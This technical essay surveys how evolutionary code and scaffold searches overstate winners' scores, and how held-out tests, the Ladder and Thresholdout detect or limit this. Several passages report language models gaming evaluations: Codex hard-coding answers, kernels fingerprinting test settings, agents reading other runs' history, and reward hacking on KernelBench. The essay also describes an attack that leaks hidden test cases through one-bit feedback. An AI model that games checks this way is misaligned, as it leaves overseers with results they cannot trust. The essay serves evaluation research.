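Suppose a search has produced 50 scaffolds, each of which would answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run. The evaluator scores each one on 90 independent answers, so the standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 90) = 0.0516, or about 5.2 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring scaffold will therefore score about 2.25 × 5.16 ≈ 11.6 points too high, at nearly 52%, and a fresh test would give about 40%.

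The inflation grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly:

| Equally good candidates | Highest score, in standard deviations above the mean | Inflation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.7 points |

It shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many.

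Selection inflates the winner's score most when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its own score is right on average. With three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected inflation is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when all three are equally good. (The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that all candidates share also add less inflation, because they don't affect which candidate wins.

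The general proof, in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's score is at least as high as that candidate's and its true quality is no higher, so its score minus its true quality is at least as large. This difference averages zero for the truly best candidate, so it averages zero or more for the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the winner's score can be compared with the truly best candidate's quality, which gives a different and usually smaller error. Anyone who plans to use the winner needs to know how far its score overstates its own quality.

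The example assumed 90 independent answers, but evaluators often ask 30 questions three times each. The effect depends on how consistent the answers are. Suppose every scaffold has a 70% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. The average score is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the expected inflation to 9.2 points, because part of the variation is now between questions, which are the same for every scaffold.

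At the other extreme, each scaffold always solves certain questions and never solves the others, and the solved questions differ between scaffolds. The second and third rounds then only repeat the first, so the evaluator effectively has 30 answers per scaffold. The winner's score is repeatable on those questions, but it overstates accuracy on new questions by about 20 points. Extra rounds average out only the randomness in a scaffold's answers, so reducing the error from the choice of questions requires more questions.

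### Evolved scaffolds against majority voting

Gideoni and colleagues found this kind of inflation in real searches for scaffolds. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling, which evaluated 50 scaffolds. The validation set, used to choose the winners, had 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The test set was the 2025 AIME, and both sets had three rounds. Every scaffold used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer the questions.

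The accuracy of the winning scaffolds dropped by more than 10 points from validation to test for all three methods. The 2025 questions are probably harder, so selection can't explain the whole drop. Accuracy dropped by only about 5 points for majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Nobody had picked it out of 50 for its score on the 2024 questions, so those 5 points are a reasonable estimate of the difference in difficulty. Selection would then account for the other 5 or more. The estimated noise, about 2.2 points for three rounds, predicts a similar effect, since 2.25 × 2.2 is 5.0. The agreement is only rough, because that noise was measured on majority voting and not on the evolved scaffolds.

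They also ran the winners ten more times, and accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported. I find this more convincing than the drop on the test set, because the questions were the same and only chance differed. The re-evaluation also removed the apparent lead of independent sampling over the other search methods. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the one found by independent sampling. On the original test, majority voting did better than every scaffold the searches had chosen.

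That probability compares two scaffolds at a time. To choose among many, Gideoni and colleagues propose the probability of dominance. It is the share of all possible combinations of past scores, one from each scaffold, in which a given scaffold scores highest, with credit for ties split. Independent sampling that used this measure with an evaluation cascade produced a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the test set and did about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

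The measure protects against choosing a scaffold whose average depends on a rare success. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, but it loses 90% of the time to one that always scores 20%. With more than two candidates, however, the measure can favour those whose scores vary more. Suppose scaffold A has scored 40 and 44, B has scored 42 twice, and C has scored 38 and 46. All three average 42, and each pair is evenly matched, but C has the highest score in half of the combinations, while A and B each have it in a quarter. The average is therefore worth checking too. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers, here ten rounds of the 30 questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

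### One run or forty

Luck also varies between whole runs, even if the evaluator gives a program exactly the same score every time. Oved and colleagues measured this with their grid of 40 runs by 200 iterations. They replayed the stored scores to calculate the best score to expect from any number of runs of any length, and then ranked the three systems. These are the ranks for full-length runs:

| Task | EvoX, 1 → 40 runs | OpenEvolve, 1 → 40 runs | AdaEvolve, 1 → 40 runs |
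|---|---|---|---|
| Planning data transfers | 3rd → 1st | 2nd → 3rd | 1st → 2nd |
| Serving language models | 2nd → tied 2nd | 3rd → tied 2nd | 1st → 1st |
| Scheduling transactions | 2nd → 3rd | 3rd → 2nd | 1st → 1st |
| Heilbronn problem | 2nd → 1st | 3rd → 3rd | 1st → 2nd |
| Circle packing | 1st → 1st | 3rd → 3rd | 2nd → 2nd |

The one-run score is the average of all 40 runs, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the reversals. A system with a modest average but widely varying results can overtake a steadier one when the user keeps the best of 40 runs. On data transfers, EvoX's expected score was about 50% higher for the best of 40 runs than for one run, while AdaEvolve's was only 6% higher.

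A paper that reports one run per system may therefore rank the systems wrongly, because a run can be unusually good or bad. Even a ranking that is correct for one run may be wrong for someone who can run each system forty times. The length of the runs matters too. With 800 candidates, a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best on the language-model task with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, so a comparison at either setting would favour one of them. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting the best score for each combination of runs and iterations, which requires no additional runs.

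Their own ranking at the full budget of forty runs, which they treat as correct, depends on the single best program from each system, so another forty runs might give a different order. The top scores on the transaction task also come from exploits, and the pricing flaw in the data-transfer task may have affected that reversal.

### Reusing the same test cases

Running a winner again on the same cases doesn't show whether it does well only on those cases. Each comparison on a fixed set also gives the search a little information about the set, which then influences later candidates.

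In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how far selection inflates a score. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

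The same problem appeared in GEPA, an established system that evolves instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores showed gains of 38.8 points on one task and 18.8 on another, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2.

An inflated score can also slow the search by causing it to reject better candidates. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70% but it scored 78% by luck. A candidate with a true accuracy of 75% then loses if it scores 76%. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this, although they couldn't isolate the cause.

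A larger selection set made the scores less inflated but didn't always lead to better instructions. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain by 6 to 11 points on question classification and made no clear difference on mathematics. In GEPA, the small set left enough budget for about ten times as much search, and the real gains were just as large as with the large set. A small, noisy set can therefore be good enough to guide a search, as long as nobody treats its final score as a reliable measure of the real gain. These experiments evolved instructions, so the exact figures may not carry over to code.

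### A bound on the inflation

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for how large the inflation can get, whatever the search does. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

r = B·√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The symbols mean the following:

- r is the largest overstatement that the guarantee allows.
- B is the range of possible scores, for example 100 if a candidate can score from 0 to 100 on each case.
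- k is the number of bits of feedback that the search receives. A loop that learns only whether each candidate beat the incumbent receives one bit per iteration.
- N is the number of test cases, which the evaluator must draw independently at random.
- β is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

The true score is the average over all the cases the evaluator could have drawn.

The proof starts by listing, before the test cases are drawn, what the search would do after every possible sequence of feedback. With k bits there are at most 2ᵏ sequences, which together with the starting program lead to at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. Each candidate is fixed before the draw, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies to it. The chance that its measured score is more than r too high is therefore at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this bound to β/2ᵏ⁺¹ for each candidate keeps the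 chance that any candidate's score is more than r too high to at most β, and solving for r gives the formula. If the search uses random choices, the same argument works once those choices are fixed.

Consider a search with 10 iterations, one bit per iteration, three test cases and a 5% risk. Then k = 10, N = 3 and β = 0.05, so

r = B·√((11 × 0.693 + 2.996) / 6) ≈ 1.33B

An overstatement can't be larger than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing here. Three cases are too few even for a single program chosen in advance, for which r would be 0.78B. The table shows how many cases it takes to bring r down to 0.1B, or 10 points on a scale of 100, at the same risk:

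| Search | Bits of feedback | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program, chosen in advance | 0 | About 180 |
| 10 iterations, better or worse | 10 | About 530 |
| 200 iterations, better or worse | 200 | About 7,100 |
| 10 iterations, three exact measurements each | 1,920 | About 67,000 |

The last row counts 64 bits per measurement, the usual size of a number in a computer. Detailed feedback can make a search more productive, as it did for the cloud scheduler that Cheng and colleagues evolved, but it makes the final score much harder to guarantee.

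The formula covers the worst possible search, and most searches fit the cases much less closely. In Hu and Tang's loops, each generation had five possible outcomes (one of four rewrites, or none), or about 46 bits over 20 generations. With 256 items, the formula allows an overstatement of 26 points, but Hu and Tang measured 1 to 5. A score with a large r therefore has no guarantee, but it is not necessarily wrong by that amount.

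The guarantee also requires that the feedback be the search's only source of information about the chosen cases. It doesn't hold if the cases were in the language model's training data or in its prompt.

### Programs that recognise their test cases

Gallego shows that a cleverer proof could not give a much smaller r if programs can recognise which kind of test case they are running on.

Suppose the cases fall into m equally common groups, and a program can tell which group a case belongs to. It can then score σ above some base score on certain groups and σ below it on others. By chance, the evaluator's set contains more cases from some groups than from others. The attack arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on the first group and badly on the second, and compares it with one that gets the base score everywhere. The one-bit answer shows which group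 in the pair has more cases in the set.

After m/2 comparisons, the attack builds a program that does well on the more common group in every pair and badly on the other. Across all possible cases the gains and losses cancel, so the program's true score equals the base score. Its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) on average, if m is at most N/4. With 48 cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six comparisons guarantee an average inflation of at least about 3 points out of 100. In Gallego's simulation, the average inflation was 14 points.

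The number of bits is m/2, so this inflation grows with √(k/N), as r does when k is large. The two results differ only by a constant factor. Gallego checked both with the proof assistant Lean, assuming two classical inequalities.

Programs can often recognise their test cases, because the evaluator has to pass them the input size and other settings. In Gallego's GPU-kernel experiments, language models wrote such programs without being told to game the score.

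The attack gets much weaker if the cases come from a huge range in which no single value is likely. If a program can name at most L particular cases, and no possible case has a probability above μ, the average inflation is at most 2σL·√(μ/N). With N = 2,048 test cases, L = 128 and μ = 1/100,000, this bound is 0.018σ. If the cases instead fall into 128 recognisable groups, the attack guarantees an inflation of at least 0.031σ and reached about 0.14σ in simulation. A wide range protects only against programs that name specific cases. It doesn't stop a program that treats all large inputs differently from all small ones, because that program doesn't need a list of cases.

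### Ways to correct or prevent the inflation

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which combine each score with an estimate made beforehand. In practice, this pulls the winner's score back towards the average, by an amount that Hu and Tang derive. Suppose the true quality of the candidates in one generation has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the independent noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and true differences account for 9/25, or 36%, of their variance. The best of four will score about 5.2 points above the average, but only 36% of that lead, or about 1.9 points, is real.

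The adjustment takes almost no extra work if the evaluator stores the result for each test case. When Hu and Tang scored candidates on 16 items, it brought the winners' average lead within 0.6 points of the held-out figure; without it, the gap was 5.0 points. It worked less well for whole loops on a reused set, where it removed most of the average error across all runs but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

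Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for replacing the incumbent: statistical tests, a Bayesian threshold and a second check on the other half of the items. None produced better instructions over whole runs than accepting the highest score. On question classification, one of the tests lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it also rejected changes that worked.

Another approach limits what the search can learn from the test cases. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents such a method for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The method rounds a new score to a multiple of a set margin and releases it only if the unrounded score beats the previous best by that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.02 and a previous best of 0.62, the method reports 0.62 for a candidate that scores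 0.63, and 0.64 for one that scores 0.647.

Since scores can't exceed 1, the best score can rise only a limited number of times, so the whole history of answers carries little information. The Ladder's worst error grows roughly with the cube root of log(submissions)/cases. With the method used by Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, the worst error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real submissions from one competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two gave nearly the same ranking.

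The Ladder helps more in longer searches. With a margin of 0.05 and 100,000 candidates, the most that AlphaEvolve's service allows, Blum and Hardt's counting argument puts the information in the Ladder's answers at about 505 bits, compared with 100,000 bits for a plain better-or-worse answer per candidate. For 200 candidates, the argument gives 307 bits, more than the 200 bits from better-or-worse answers. The Ladder also hides improvements smaller than its margin, which is a serious drawback if a 1% improvement matters. A variant sets the margin automatically, based on whether an improvement is statistically significant.

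A reusable holdout is a second set of cases that the search can use only indirectly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a version called Thresholdout. The search uses its own cases freely. To check a candidate, Thresholdout compares the average score on those cases with the average on the second set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added, to keep details of the second set from reaching the search.

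The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the second set, as long as the number of times Thresholdout detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. These are rates of growth, so they don't show whether 50 cases would be enough for a particular search. Thresholdout fits evolutionary search better than the Ladder in one respect. Islands and archives need scores for many candidates besides the best one, and Thresholdout can leave those scores unchanged and check only the occasional new incumbent.

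Fresh items are simpler than either method for someone who only needs an unbiased figure at the end. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the late incumbent on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items used for its candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred items.

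If the fresh cases also decide the winner, selection will inflate its score again, though by less. For example, if a user compares five finalists on 300 fresh cases each, and all five have a true accuracy of 40%, the highest score will still be about 3.3 points too high on average. It is safer to choose one program first and then test only that one.

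## Testing the winner on cases the search never saw

Once a user has chosen a winner, the next step is a held-out test, which uses only cases that neither the search nor its feedback used. The test should include new kinds of cases too. Fresh cases of the same kind show whether the winner's score was lucky, but not whether it has specialised in something that all the search's cases had in common. For example, a program evolved only on grids of 256 × 256 points may do well on new grids of that size and badly on every other size.

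### How to build the test

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) shows how to test on fresh cases of the same kind. A language model evolved control programs for six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, with ten searches per task. The search scored every program on random seeds 0 to 9 and stored the best one from each generation. Farmer ran the stored programs on seeds 1000 to 1099 only after the search ended, and avoided seeds 100 to 199 because a pilot experiment had already used them.

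In four tasks, the final winner beat the first generation's winner on the new seeds in all ten searches. On Acrobot, where the program swings a jointed arm up to a target height, scores also rose during the search, but six of the ten final winners did worse on the new seeds than the first-generation winners from the same searches. The median change was −6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −18.6 to +8.0, so the test shows no reliable gain or loss.

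New kinds of cases are harder to design, because they must differ from the search's cases without requiring anything the module was never meant to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) solves this by combining features. One of its 30 programming tasks is a database whose visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A hidden test may use all three in one query, which the specification already requires the database to support. One program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

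On another task, a search for a C compiler ended with a 2,900-line table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate in the search was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher. The archive of earlier candidates is therefore worth keeping after the winner fails.

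Leaving the test cases out of the evaluator is not enough to hide them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents worked on improving a program that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts. One of them, OpenAI's Codex, wrote the answers for individual recordings into the program in all three of its runs. The researchers then added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The stored answers disappeared, but it is unclear which of the four changes was responsible.

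Isolation mattered because agents had read another run's work through shared version history and left notes for future runs. The search should therefore have no access to:

- the held-out cases and their answers, including in error messages
- any description of them in the prompt, the specification or the code comments
- the winner's results on them
- files, notes or version history from other runs that contain any of these

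The test should run after the winner is final, with a pass mark that nobody changes afterwards. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes a search for scaffolds that use fewer tokens, the researchers fix the measurements and tolerances before the search begins and test only a frozen candidate. If it fails, they reject it and don't use the result to improve it.

### Kernels that fit only their test settings

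Gallego's GPU-kernel experiments show in detail what such a test can find. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for an Apple graphics processor, in one suite of 10 scientific tasks and another of 12 cryptographic tasks. Each run was a (1+1) loop of 10 to 15 iterations. The model received the task description, the incumbent kernel and detailed results for three configurations (combinations of input size and other settings).

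A kernel's score was the geometric mean of its speeds on the three configurations, each measured as a fraction of what the hardware could achieve. Any wrong output made the score zero. After the run, Gallego tested the winner on one held-out configuration with a new size, a new setting or differently distributed data.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, defined as a score at least 1.05 times that of the starting program. On the held-out configuration, 16 of the 53 (30%) fell below 1.05 or gave wrong output. Ten of these were slower than the starting program, four were about as fast and two were wrong. Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

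| Cause | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong code on a branch the search never ran | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy fitted to the measured data | 3 | 0 |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | 0 |
| Branch written for a disclosed held-out configuration | 0 | 4 |
| Other wins | 0 | 33 |

The instructions required kernels that worked for any setting, but many of the winners behaved differently when they detected the evaluator's own test settings. Gallego calls this fingerprinting.

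The clearest example comes from a cryptographic task in which the kernel multiplies values from *d* tables. All three search configurations had *d* = 2. Opus wrote a fast branch for that case and left the general one slow. In outline:

```c
if (d == 2) {
    // hand-tuned, three multiplications per pair of entries
} else {
    // general loop that the search never measured
}
```

During the search, this kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program. On the held-out configuration, with *d* = 3 and a different number system, its performance was only 0.90 times the starting program's. Gallego's instructions had prohibited hard-coding such settings. The kernel did not break this rule, since it read *d* at run time and then branched on it.

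The same failure can occur without a branch. For another task, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine, and the new version needed more of the processor's fastest memory. The search configurations used the routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting program. The held-out configuration used it 15 times per thread, which exhausted the fast memory, and the kernel ran at only 0.34 times the starting program's speed.

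An unmeasured branch can also be wrong instead of slow. In a statistical simulation, the search used 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and Opus wrote a separate version for each:

```c
if (d == 8)       run_8();
else if (d == 16) run_16();
else              run_32();   // also receives d = 24
```

One kernel reached a 10.6-fold speedup in the search but gave wrong output on the held-out case with 24 dimensions, because it treated them as 32. The other wrong kernel, from Gemini, had a tiny error in a constant that only the held-out number system used. GPT-5.5's kernel had the correct constant, and its speedup was 46-fold in the search and 27-fold on the held-out configuration.

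Sometimes the task description gave the held-out configuration away. Three of the 12 cryptographic descriptions did so by mistake. One of them named SHAKE128, a variant of the hash function in the search, along with its settings. Gemini's winner contained a branch for exactly those settings:

```c
if (msg_bytes == 32 && rate_bytes == 168 && out_bytes == 256) {
    // fast path for SHAKE128
}
```

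One winner passed with a speed-up of 15.7, which shows only that the model had used the description. Three other winners did the same. If we count these four and leave out the two failures with no room for improvement, 18 of the 53 wins (34%) were either disclosed cases or real failures.

A winner can also fit the measured data without testing any setting. In one task, the kernel sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. The search data spread the points evenly, so Gemini gave each bucket to one worker:

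```c
for (each point in my_bucket)    // about one point if the data are even
    total = add(total, point);
```

About 38% of the points in the held-out data fell into a single bucket, so one worker had to add them one by one while the others waited. The speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

The two harmless failures were on tasks where the held-out configuration left no room for improvement. In the search, Gemini's kernel for a number-theoretic transform was 1.40 times as fast as the starting program, with most of the gain on small inputs. The held-out input was so large that memory speed limited both programs, and the speedup fell to 1.01. The speedup for Opus's wave simulation fell from 1.26 to 1.00 because both versions already used 97% of what the hardware allowed in the held-out test. These improvements are real, but they don't help anyone who runs only the larger inputs.

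### Removing the disclosed configurations

Gallego tested whether disclosure had caused the special branches by running the three affected tasks again with all three models, once with the original description and once without the held-out details. With the details, four of the nine winners contained a branch written for the held-out configuration. Without them, all four branches disappeared. One new branch appeared because GPT-5.5 tuned its kernel for each of several digest widths, including the held-out one, which is a published standard. The kernel's speedup was about 20.8 times both in the search and on the held-out configuration.

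The effect on passing was less clear. Seven of the nine winners passed with the details and eight without. All the changes were in one task, where the held-out configuration used a different modulus:

| Model | Speed-up with modulus disclosed | Speed-up with modulus hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego concludes that disclosure hid GPT-5.5's failure. This is plausible, because its winner under disclosure had a branch for the held-out modulus. But the other two models moved the opposite way, and each result comes from one run, so chance could explain much of the table. The evidence that disclosure causes special branches is stronger, because anyone can read the branches in the code.

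The main study also had only one run for each combination of task and model, all on one chip, the Apple M1 Pro. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval around the 30% failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs, one win didn't recur and another transferred again. The third, on the task with *d* tables, scored 0.89 on the held-out configuration, almost the same as before. This time the code didn't branch on *d*, but Opus had optimised multiplication for only one of the two number systems.

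### Why another study found 74%

Zhao and colleagues reported much higher rates in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Three models from late 2025 improved code over 100 steps, with three trials per task. The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which models write faster versions of standard operations, and ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, such as packing and scheduling.

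The search used only a proxy that took less compute to measure than the real goal. For KernelBench, the proxy was the kernel's speed on its own, and the real test was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. For ALE-Bench, the proxy was a small set of test instances, and the real test was the full hidden set. Of the optimisations, 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench improved the proxy but not the real result.

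The two studies define failure differently:

| | Gallego | Zhao and colleagues, KernelBench |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The same kernel on another configuration | Training a whole model with the kernel in it |
| Failure | Below 1.05 times the starting program, or wrong output | No faster than the original, or a failed test |
| Rate calculated over | Runs that won in the search | All tasks |
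| Length of search | 10 to 15 iterations | 100 steps |
| Failure rate | 30% | 73.8% |

Gallego's rate would be 25% over all 65 runs, so the choice of denominator doesn't explain the difference. The real test probably explains more of it. If an operation takes 5% of the training time, making it 1.2 times as fast saves less than 1% of the total, a saving that ordinary timing noise can hide.

Such small shares are realistic. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured seven workloads in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* and found that kernels of this kind could affect 8.9% to 58.2% of the running time. For transformers, the networks behind language models, they put the realistic overall gain at about 1%. Some of the 73.8% may therefore be sound kernels with little effect on the whole program, although Zhao and colleagues call all of them reward hacking.

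Such kernels still disappoint anyone who wants faster training, and some make performance worse. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels that score well in isolation routinely slow down in the software that companies use to run language models. A failure in the whole program is a good reason not to install a kernel, but it doesn't prove that the kernel exploited the evaluator.

The gap grew during the search. The share of KernelBench tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. Zhao and colleagues call these figures percentages of reward hacking in the abstract, but in the text they describe them as the gap between the two success rates. The search may find the easiest real improvements early and later find more ways to raise the proxy alone.

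They also tried self-critique. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included the warning. These are the shares of optimisations with a proxy gain and no real gain:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
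| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so part of the pattern may be chance. Reviewing each improvement gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench, which had only ten problems. Self-critique is easy to try, but these results don't justify relaxing the held-out test.

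The scaffold may matter too. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, repeated the kernel test on 38 pairs of kernels and training programs. Reward hacking fell from 55% with their original scaffold to 32% with an evolved one. They could not tell which scaffold change was responsible.

### What to vary and what to measure

A held-out setting is useful only if the model can't predict it. Cryptographic standards use a handful of moduli, so a model can write a branch for each without seeing the test. There are far more possible input sizes, but models tend to predict powers of two. In two of Gallego's simulations, the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 points wide, and these sizes exposed kernels with special branches for 256, 1,024 or 2,048. A size drawn at random from a wide range is even harder to predict.

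A good test varies the distribution of the data and how the rest of the program uses the module, because unusual sizes alone don't expose every failure. The bucket kernel failed because the data were unevenly distributed, and the multiplication routine failed because a larger calculation used it more often.

Some changes to the test inputs may be unfair. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends kernels written for a known input size, because choices such as how to divide the work among threads depend on that size. Testing other sizes would measure robustness instead of speed. The paper does not defend kernels that exploit the test data, such as one that returns its input unchanged because every test value is positive.

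Testing only the known sizes is reasonable if the module will never receive any others, but the code should then reject all other sizes. If users expect it to handle any size, testing one is not enough. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes kernels that pass at one size and fail at others. Varying the sizes and comparing the outputs with a high-precision reference caught all 9 faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones.

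The test also needs inputs that the module must reject. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the additional failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted, because the standard suite checked only valid ones.

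If the purpose of the search is speed, the held-out test should measure speed as well as correctness. Of the nine kernels that Gallego found to be tuned only for the measured settings, eight gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting program. The test should time the winner and the starting program on the same cases and require a speedup larger than the measurement noise.

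Each failure should go into the records with its cause and the evidence for it, because the remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause of failure | What to change before the next search |
|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | Measure more settings, including unusual ones |
| Wrong code on an unused branch | Run every branch and check its output |
| Strategy fitted to the data | Vary how the data are distributed |
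| No room for improvement | Nothing in the module, but decide whether the gain matters where it exists |

A text search for conditions such as `d == 2` takes seconds and finds most explicit branches. It would have missed the multiplication routine and the wrong constant, so it can't replace running the code. Causes can also be ambiguous. Gallego used a language model to classify 21 cases, and a second model, working independently, chose the same category for 15 of them. It is therefore best to store the relevant code and measurements with the label.

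If the task description discloses a held-out configuration, the winner passes that case, so the test result doesn't show the problem. Someone should compare the description with the held-out cases before the search starts and replace any case it mentions.

### What each use of the test costs

Once someone has diagnosed a failure and changed the evaluator, the prompt or the starting program in response, the case that revealed the failure has influenced the search, even if the language model never sees it. Passing that case later shows that the known problem is gone, but it is weaker evidence about other cases than passing a new one would be.

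Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a module with no real improvement has a 10% chance of passing, and a team changes the search after each failure and tests the new winner on fresh cases. If none of the winners is a real improvement, the chance that one passes within five tests is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Reusing the same cases can raise that chance further.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) apply the same counting argument as Gallego's bound to a search where the only feedback is whether each candidate beat the best so far. With 5,000 test items and at most 50 submissions, the first accepted model's score is reliable to within 2.4 percentage points. The margin grows to 4.7 points by the seventh improvement.

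In practice, a reused test may lose little of its value. Bertran and colleagues had research agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, and found that this one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores or better. They saw little overfitting in ordinary use. But when they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The loss therefore depends on what information the search has access to and how aggressively it exploits that access.

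A search can overfit to test scores if it uses them to choose which code to keep, even when the program that writes the code never sees them. Srikanth and colleagues chose between research agents by how well their solutions did on hidden data. The agents never saw these scores during their own searches, but the outer search used them to select the next agent. The researchers therefore tested the final agents on four other benchmarks not used in the selection.

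A search that needs hidden scores to choose a winner should follow the same pattern, with one set of cases for the search, another for choosing among the finalists and a third for testing the winner. *AIRA_2* (2026) warns that using one set for both the search and the final choice inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. A mechanism such as Thresholdout can keep the second set usable for longer, but Dwork and colleagues give it a fixed budget, and it stops answering queries once the budget runs out.

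When the winner fails a held-out case, the simplest course is to move that case into the search's evaluator and draw a new one for the next held-out test. This is easy when a random seed can generate the cases, but real examples may be much harder to replace. Only four of the 258 recordings in the Quran study contained something other than recitation. On the held-out set, Codex identified and divided the verses better than the other agent, but lost overall because it failed to reject one such recording. Rare cases like these are best kept for the last test, and a team that has only a few should collect more before it relies on the result.

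## Using models and evolved programs as judges

Some requirements are hard to write as a test, such as "solve the problem in general and don't just fit the examples". A language model can read the code and judge it against such a requirement. Other requirements can be measured, but each measurement takes days, so a faster program has to predict the result. Researchers have also evolved the evaluator, or let it change along with the programs it scores.

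### Language models as judges of code

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested how well a model can recognise programs that cheat. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, most of the test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. It could read and change all of these, so cheating was easy. The researchers looked for it in three ways:

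- They held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and ran them after the agent had finished.
- They checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files.
- They gave a language model the problem and the finished code, and asked whether the code was a legitimate attempt, a heuristic that might only suit the tests, or a hack such as stored answers.

A person then reviewed everything that any of the methods had flagged.

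Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents cheated far more on these. OpenAI's Codex stored answers for 44% of the ambiguous problems and 0.7% of the clear ones. The judges also made more mistakes on them, as these results for 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code show:

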